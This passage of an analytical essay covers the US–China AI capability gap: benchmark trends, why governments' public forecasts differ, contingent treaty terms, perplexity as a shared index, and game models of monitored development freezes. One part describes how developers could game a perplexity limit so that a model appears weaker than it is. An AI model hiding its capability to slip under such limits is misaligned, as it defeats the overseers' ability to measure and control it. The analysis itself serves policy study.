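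The record applies only to this series. On Arena, the gap was 0.4% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026, shortly after LiveBench had shown 15%. The 3% figure also compares only the top model from each country. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, as 凤凰网 told its Chinese readers in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

Two months later, according to 祁, the scores on Artificial Analysis's latest index were 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for the best models from OpenAI and Google, and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Kimi's score was 28% below the leader's, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3% because the two figures come from different indexes and different pairs of models.

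Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version and twelfth on the new one. In CAISI's results, models that were two points apart in maths were more than 30 apart on programming and puzzles, so a change of tests could by itself produce an 18-point gap. 祁 thinks the revision was reasonable because what matters most now is whether a model can finish long, difficult work on its own.

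New releases also played a part, since the three American models at the top all came out in November. Before the revision, Kimi K3 had similarly fallen from third on Artificial Analysis in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A Chinese release may also have been missing in December, since the new US chip rule was likely to delay the flagship model Z.AI had planned for November.

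To calculate how much of the change each cause explains, someone would need to score October's best models on the new tests. If those models were already 15 points apart, the later releases added only three points to the gap. If they were six points apart, the releases added 12.

A real slowdown in China is possible but hard to see in these figures. The US rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, too late to have weakened models that were already on the December list. Better defences against distillation might have had an effect earlier in the autumn. But the gap jumps with each new American model and falls with each new Chinese one, so one reading taken just after three American releases is weak evidence of the trend.

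The new tests probably explain much of the change, in which case October's 3% understated the gap. The evidence for a real shift would be much stronger if Chinese models were still this far behind after their next round of releases.

### Why scores don't reveal the cause

Even with a perfect series of scores, the two governments could still disagree about how the gap will change. In Gan's equation, the gap stays at six points if the leader's research gains 0.8 points a month more than the follower's and diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. It also stays at six points if the research advantage is 0.3 points and diffusion closes 5%. Past scores would show the same gap in both cases, but if AI then adds one point a month to the leader's research advantage, the gap settles at 13.5 points in the first case and 26 in the second.

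Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released, though CAISI tested one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap from 20 points to 36. On rewriting programs, including Mythos Preview makes hardly any difference, because it scored only two points more than GPT-5.5.

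Withholding models can create a false trend. Suppose American laboratories' internal models are three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese models are six months behind the public ones. If Chinese companies release their models as soon as they are ready, the real lag is nine months. If the American laboratories then start holding each model back for six months, the public lag falls to three months while the real lag stays at nine, and anyone following the public rankings would think China was catching up quickly.

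JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties, so their true position usually emerges only when a surprising model appears. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Americans in this way, and some people in China have called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek".

Informed people can therefore interpret the same week's news differently. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have reduced the American lead from months to weeks. The next day, the two government institutes published their finding that Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, but it also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who said, "I don't think anybody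 truly knows what's going on."

### What people in each country expect

Most public statements from Washington and Beijing describe the present gap and give no explicit forecast. They also don't divide neatly into Washington expecting a growing lead and Beijing expecting a shrinking one.

Among the heads of American laboratories, Dario Amodei has come closest to predicting a compounding lead. But in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that this might happen, provided that China could not get advanced chips. Anthropic's advice to avoid helping China catch up also suggests that the company sees the lead as conditional, since it would have less reason to give that advice if it thought the lead would grow whatever the government did.

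American officials have mostly talked about who is ahead now. After the Kimi K3 tests, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" (quoted in Damus, 2026). He credited the country's innovators and technologists but didn't say whether the lead was growing.

US policies suggest that the official forecast has changed. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China built it first. The Trump administration does not rely on a single assumption and prefers policies that could work in several scenarios. That may be why it has licensed some advanced chips for sale to China while restricting others.

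Analysts who follow the competition from the United States also disagree. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that China was six to eight months behind and not falling further back, but he thought it was becoming more reliant on American technology to keep pace. On this view, the lag is stable only while China has access to that technology. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, doubts that American dominance can last.

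In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, goes further and argues that any lead in software is temporary. Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and estimates that the AI gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Graylin also cites tests in which GPT-5.5, which is publicly available, matched Mythos at hacking soon after Mythos appeared. CAISI's results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on hacking challenges but much worse at building attacks from software flaws. Both models are also American, so the example shows how quickly one US company can catch another.

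Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gives almost the same estimate as Graylin. Zhang told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute, said Chinese models were broadly comparable to the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities. China Daily is a state newspaper, so these are also views the government is content for foreigners to hear.

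Other Chinese readers took the narrow gap to mean that frontier progress was slowing. Caixin Global's machine-written online summary of the Stanford report (2026) described a phase of "diminishing technological returns". If that were right, a follower would have little to fear from a leader that moved first. However, the report's chapter on performance describes rapid progress, with AI outpacing the tests.

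Within China, Qi takes the opposite view and worries that recursive self-improvement could make the gap last, which is close to Amodei's forecast. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has also warned about American models. According to ABC News, he named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. His warning is about present danger, but a minister who expected the American lead to disappear soon might worry less about it.

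China's official plans assume that the country can catch up. A 2017 plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the target is weak evidence that officials expect to meet it, because governments also set ambitious targets to encourage effort.

### A contest with no finish line

Some people think having the better model matters less than using AI more widely. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption. Graylin argues that there is no finish line, because rivals can copy each advance and the benefits go to whoever uses AI most effectively.

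Graylin points out that approving an AI model for sensitive American defence work can take more than a year, and that American forces reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If such delays are typical, they can erase a lead of several months before the armed forces benefit from it. The argument is weaker for uses that need no such approval, including a laboratory's own research.

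Measuring adoption doesn't end the disagreement either, because the two governments would still have to agree on whose adoption to count. CSIS compares three surveys. In one from 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. In another from 2025, 26% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15% of working-age Chinese. A third found almost no difference between businesses in Greater China and North America.

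### Who gains from which forecast

A state can use a public forecast to bargain. In the earlier example with a 60:40 balance of power, the leader can cut the follower's demand from 49.5 units to 9 by convincing the follower that the lead will grow, whether or not the leader believes it.

At home, the same government may gain by saying the opposite. Officials who want tighter export controls or money for research have a stronger case if the lead appears to be shrinking. Companies and laboratories also have reasons to prefer one forecast over another.

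| Speaker | Listener | Forecast that helps the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's negotiators | Follower | The lead will grow |
| Leader's security officials | Their own legislature | The lead will shrink without tighter controls |
| Leader's AI companies | Investors | The lead will last |
| Leader's chip makers | Their own government | Controls won't preserve the lead |
| Follower's negotiators | Leader | The gap will close despite controls |
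| Follower's laboratories | Their own government | The gap will widen without more support |

Each of these audiences can also hear the messages meant for the others. An American official who warns Congress that China is catching up also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to hold out. A Chinese laboratory that asks for help with a chip shortage also tells Washington that the controls are working.

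Graylin says that the loudest supporters of the idea of decisive strategic advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. This may be true of some companies, but a forecast can be right even if the people making it benefit from it. People who expect AI to be decisive are also more likely to found AI companies. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which could also have shaped his views.

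Forecasts that go against the speaker's interests are more credible. 祁's warning is an example, because it weakens China's bargaining position if American officials read it. Still, 祁 is an entrepreneur writing for Chinese readers and may not have considered the warning's effect on negotiations.

An observer learns little from a statement that officials would probably make whatever they believed. Suppose the observer thinks American officials are equally likely to expect the lead to grow or to shrink. Suppose also that officials who expect growth publicly predict it 90% of the time, while those who expect the lead to shrink still predict growth 70% of the time because it helps in negotiations. Hearing the prediction should then raise the observer's estimate that officials expect growth only from 50% to 56%. Seeing an expensive action that 60% of officials who expect growth would take, but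 only 15% of the others, should raise it from 50% to 80%.

### What behaviour reveals

Spending on chips is one such action, though it can be hard to interpret. JPMorganChase's research arm estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. That shows they expect AI to be valuable, but not that they expect to pull away from China, because they are also competing with one another.

China's treatment of imported chips is more revealing. Graylin reports that even after Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any. A government that thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead would probably want every chip it could get. Beijing's restraint suggests it either expects a long contest in which its own chip industry will matter more, or doesn't trust Washington to keep selling.

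Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the company thought more computing power now was worth a considerable legal and commercial risk. Chinese officials and laboratories may therefore have different forecasts.

American policy is also mixed. Selling H200s to China is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead will decide everything. It fits better with confidence that the lead is safe, or with the view that sales and market share matter more.

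Secrecy is harder to interpret. A laboratory might give up the income from selling its models because it expects them to speed up its own research, or because it fears misuse or theft. Followers' secrecy may be easier to interpret. Leading Chinese companies now publish the weights of many of their best models, and if they stopped, it would probably be because they thought they had an advantage worth protecting.

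A rival may learn more from the timing and length of the agreements a government seeks than from either of these. A government that expects to become weaker should want a long, binding agreement soon. One that expects to become stronger should prefer to wait, or to sign a short agreement and renegotiate later. But a government may also hurry because it fears accidents, regardless of who is ahead. The terms it seeks help distinguish the two motives. A government worried mainly about accidents would press for testing and incident reporting, while one worried about its relative position would press for limits that keep the gap where it is.

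## Agreements that do not require a shared forecast

Two governments can sign a deal without agreeing on a forecast if the terms depend on what happens later. They can also sign for a short period and then review the terms, or limit the process they disagree about so that it matters less whose forecast is right.

### Terms that follow the trend

*Contingent terms* change with a later outcome that both sides can observe. In the running example, today's power implies a 60:40 split, the leader is certain that its lead will widen, and the follower is certain that it will close. No fixed split works, because the leader wants at least 81 of the 100 units and the follower wants at least 49.5. But they could agree now to split the units 90:10 if the lead widens and 45:55 if it closes. The leader then expects 90 and the follower 55, so both prefer this to waiting.

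This works even if the governments are uncertain about the trend. The terms give each side what it would get by waiting, but without the loss of a tenth that waiting causes. Each side therefore gets a ninth more than it would by waiting, whichever way the trend goes, so the probabilities the governments assign to each trend don't matter. They do have to agree on what each trend would be worth. A leader that thinks a wider lead would bring it 99 units would object to terms that give it only 90.

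The difference between the two splits is 45 points here, but it can be smaller. Two governments that are certain of their forecasts need a difference of at least 30.5 points, the amount by which their demands exceed the total. Governments with doubts may need much less. The next table shows the earlier case of a leader that sees an 80% chance of a widening lead and a follower that sees a 50% chance, which were about two points short of a fixed deal.

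| | Split if the lead widens | Split if the lead closes | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 81:9 | 40.5:49.5 | 72.9 | 29.3 |
| Terms that follow power | 90:10 | 45:55 | 81 | 32.5 |
| Terms that change less | 75:25 | 66:34 | 73.2 | 29.5 |

In the last row, only nine points depend on the trend, and both sides still do slightly better than they would by waiting. These terms also insure the follower, which keeps 25 units instead of 10 if the lead widens. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the follower would value the last row as much as a guaranteed 29 units, compared with a guaranteed 23 for terms that follow power.

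But insurance is harder to enforce. If the lead closes, the follower could expect 55 units from a new bargain but would be entitled to only 34, so it would have good reason to demand new terms. Terms that change with the balance of power avoid this problem because neither side could do much better by breaking them.

The conflict is sharpest in the race for 10,000 units. When each state is 95% sure of winning, no fixed split satisfies both. A promise that the winner will give the loser 2,000 units would satisfy both, since each state would value it as much as about 7,460 guaranteed units and needs only 6,310 to agree. But the winner would have to give a fifth of the total to a state that could no longer force it to do so.

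Forethought considers several ways to hold a winner to such a promise. The two states could grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations, as long as each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. They could give AI systems the authority to retaliate, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not about these methods, but nobody has tested them, and officials may find them too strange to trust. Growing in proportion would also keep the balance of power fixed, so there would be no trend on which to make terms contingent.

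Governments can't combine contingent terms with a freeze on AI development, because the trend becomes visible only if both sides keep developing. A contingent deal could prevent the losses from blocked trade or poor cooperation on accidents, but most of the danger from the race would remain. Each side might even race harder, because the terms reward it for changing the size of the gap.

### An index that both sides accept

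Contingent terms need a measure of the trend. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a possible one, though for a different purpose. Pachocki wants AI developers to compare their models by perplexity, the measure of text prediction behind OpenAI's loss figures. They would set "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

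Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and explaining the drawbacks of a perplexity limit. Perplexity is easy to game and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that labs would rely on more under a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry about gaming, because a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being more capable than its score would indicate. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing AI.

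A limit rewards developers for making their models look weak, but a contingent deal, whose terms follow power, would reward both states for making theirs look strong. Each state would be tempted to train its models on the test text, which testers could guard against by collecting new text after training ends. The letter-Z trick makes a model look weak, so it is a stronger objection to using perplexity as a limit than to using it as an index for dividing gains.

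A bigger problem is that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are probably from Epoch AI's index, in which case the difference equals more than a year and a half of frontier progress.

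Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the best closed models. If it does, a follower could match the leader's perplexity while its models remained well behind.

The two governments would also have to decide whether to measure the capability gap or the lag in months. On the trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's loss, a follower seven months behind would have trailed by about 0.013 in loss at the pace before February 2026, and would trail by about 0.091 at the pace since then. The gap would be seven times as large, although the lag would still be seven months. A leader that expected AI progress to accelerate would want the treaty to use the gap, and the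 follower would want it to use the lag.

Whatever the index, each side would need to know that the other had submitted its best model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure chips that could run agreed tests on a model without revealing the model to the testers. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. The test results are also sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and governments would probably worry about this more.

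### Short terms and a review

A short agreement does not need an index, because the two sides can reassess the situation when the agreement ends. They are also usually less optimistic about the trend over the next six months than over the next decade, so they have less to disagree about.

Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. Its example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought argues that the review clause may have made the treaty possible.

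Both sides may race to be stronger at the review, and the original deal may then collapse. A standard model of contests gives a rough estimate of the loss. If two equal sides each receive a share of a prize equal to their share of the total spending, each spends a quarter of the prize. A review that reopened all 100 units would lead each side to spend 25 on preparing for it, so half the value would be lost. If the review could move the 60:40 split by at most 10 points in either direction, only 20 units would be at stake and each side would spend five.

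If the review is narrow, however, a leader that is certain its lead will widen would still prefer to wait, because it expects 81 units from waiting and at most 70 from this clause. To satisfy both governments when each is certain of its own forecast, the review would have to leave at least 30.5 units open to change. As their disagreement widens, the review must leave more units open to change, and both sides have more reason to race.

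An AI leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage between reviews and have no need to renegotiate, whereas no signatory of the Antarctic Treaty could use the 30 years to gain control of the whole continent without the others noticing. And if both sides expected the AI lead to become permanent soon after a review, each would have a strong reason to hold out until then. Short agreements therefore seem best suited to matters that neither side can use to pull away, such as incident reporting or a year's supply of chips.

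### Limiting the process in dispute

The two governments could restrict what drives the trend instead of betting on it. Chadefaux showed that shifts in power need not lead to war when states can negotiate over the sources of power, because a rising state can reassure a declining one by limiting its own growth.

Chadefaux's proof assumes that both sides are fully informed, but two governments with opposite forecasts are not. Limits can still make their disagreement less important. If the limits keep AI-driven research and copying from changing the gap much, both governments should expect it to stay roughly where it is.

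This requires limits on both processes. A freeze on the leader's research alone would let the follower catch up, which takes about 12 months in Gan's scenario. Controls on distillation and theft alone would let the leader pull away. So a leader that gives up automated research will probably want the follower to stop its own research and distillation.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A comes closest to an agreement that does not require a shared forecast. Gan describes the plan's pause from 2035 to 2040, during which each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Each side would also open its research to the other.

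Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a milder limit. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei also wants outside testing and wants governments to have the power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

Legislation of this kind binds only the country that passes it. In Gan's simulations of an assumed scenario, a stricter rule that makes the leader use older models for research lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 87%, because the follower draws close while both states' AI is at its most dangerous. Companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200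 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework, because any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Checking compliance would be hard. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most other methods in their report still needed years of research in 2024. One promising method would restrict how quickly groups of chips can exchange data, which would prevent large training runs but still let the chips serve customers. It would do less to stop automated research, because a thousand copies of a model doing research look much like a thousand copies answering customers. Economists call this sort of problem fungibility, and Chadefaux lists it among the things that make negotiations over power difficult.

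### How long a freeze can last

Gan models a freeze as a game in which each government can pause or secretly keep developing. The table shows what one government gets from each combination.

| | Rival pauses | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Develop | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan chose the values behind these payoffs and says that no evidence guides the most important ones. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both develop. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both develop. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause therefore gives each government a 90% chance of receiving 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half of the control), less 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5.

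Without monitoring, each government does better by developing, whatever its rival does, so each ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held off. Monitoring can prevent this if a government that discovers cheating has time to restart its own programme. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't notice in time and 1.0 if the rival restarts. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, cheating yields an average of 2.5, no more than complying.

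The time inspectors have to discover a secret programme shrinks during the freeze, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts a year into the freeze therefore has four times as much computing power as one that starts on the first day, and it reaches the paused leader's level sooner even though the capability gap hasn't changed. Inspectors then have to look harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32%.

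| Months into the freeze | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from the freeze, before monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the freeze. In this example, the cost of monitoring exceeds that gain after month 18.9, so voluntary cooperation cannot last beyond then.

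The date extends to month 25.5 if the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research and inspectors check that it does. This cuts the assumed risk during the freeze from 10% to 6.8%, so both sides have more to lose by cheating and can accept more monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month freeze remains for a cheater to catch up.

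The dates are sensitive to practical details. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that also limited new chips should therefore last longer. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, so it would probably need such a limit or much cheaper monitoring.

Month 18.9 is an illustration and would be a poor guide to the length of a real treaty. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as a cheating follower overtakes it. But in Gan's scenario, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, even if it waits for the freeze to end before restarting, so the follower benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

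The result also changes when Gan replaces the chosen risks with the underlying scenario's, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a freeze. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower knows it. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation ends at month 10.4.

### Whether forecasts still matter

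Two states can agree to a freeze without sharing a forecast, but each side's forecast still affects whether it will accept. Suppose a freeze preserves a 60:40 split. A leader that expects to win 90% of the value by racing will agree only if racing would destroy at least a third of the total. A follower that expects to win 55% will agree only if racing would destroy at least 27%. If the leader expects its share to shrink and the follower expects to fall further behind, both would accept a freeze even if racing destroyed nothing.

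Gan's game assumes that both sides expect the same shares from a race. The following extension gives each side its own forecast and keeps the other payoffs, and its results are not Gan's. The leader expects 90% of the control if they race, the follower expects 55%, and a freeze preserves a 60:40 split.

| | Value of a freeze | Value of a race | Gain from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2.86 | 1.96 | 0.90 |
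| Follower | 2.14 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Both still prefer the freeze because a race is much more likely to end in catastrophe. But their optimism reduces the gain available to cover monitoring and makes the follower more tempted to cheat. At Gan's monitoring cost, the freeze can't start. At half that cost, it lasts four or five months, compared with about two years if both sides expected a race to preserve the 60:40 split.

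The danger each side sees in racing matters at least as much as its forecast. With these payoffs, a leader that expects 90% would refuse even a free and perfectly monitored freeze if it thought a race had less than about a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state has a selfish reason to pause if states consider losing control of superintelligence bad enough compared with the value of winning. States are more likely to race when they are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, and doubt about this makes a pause easier to sustain.

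Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. Gan's results are consistent with this. If two states have equal capability and computing power, and a secret lead of six months would be decisive, cooperation can't start at the baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. A follower that waits to catch up before accepting a freeze may get a better split, but a freeze that either side can trust will therefore be harder to get.
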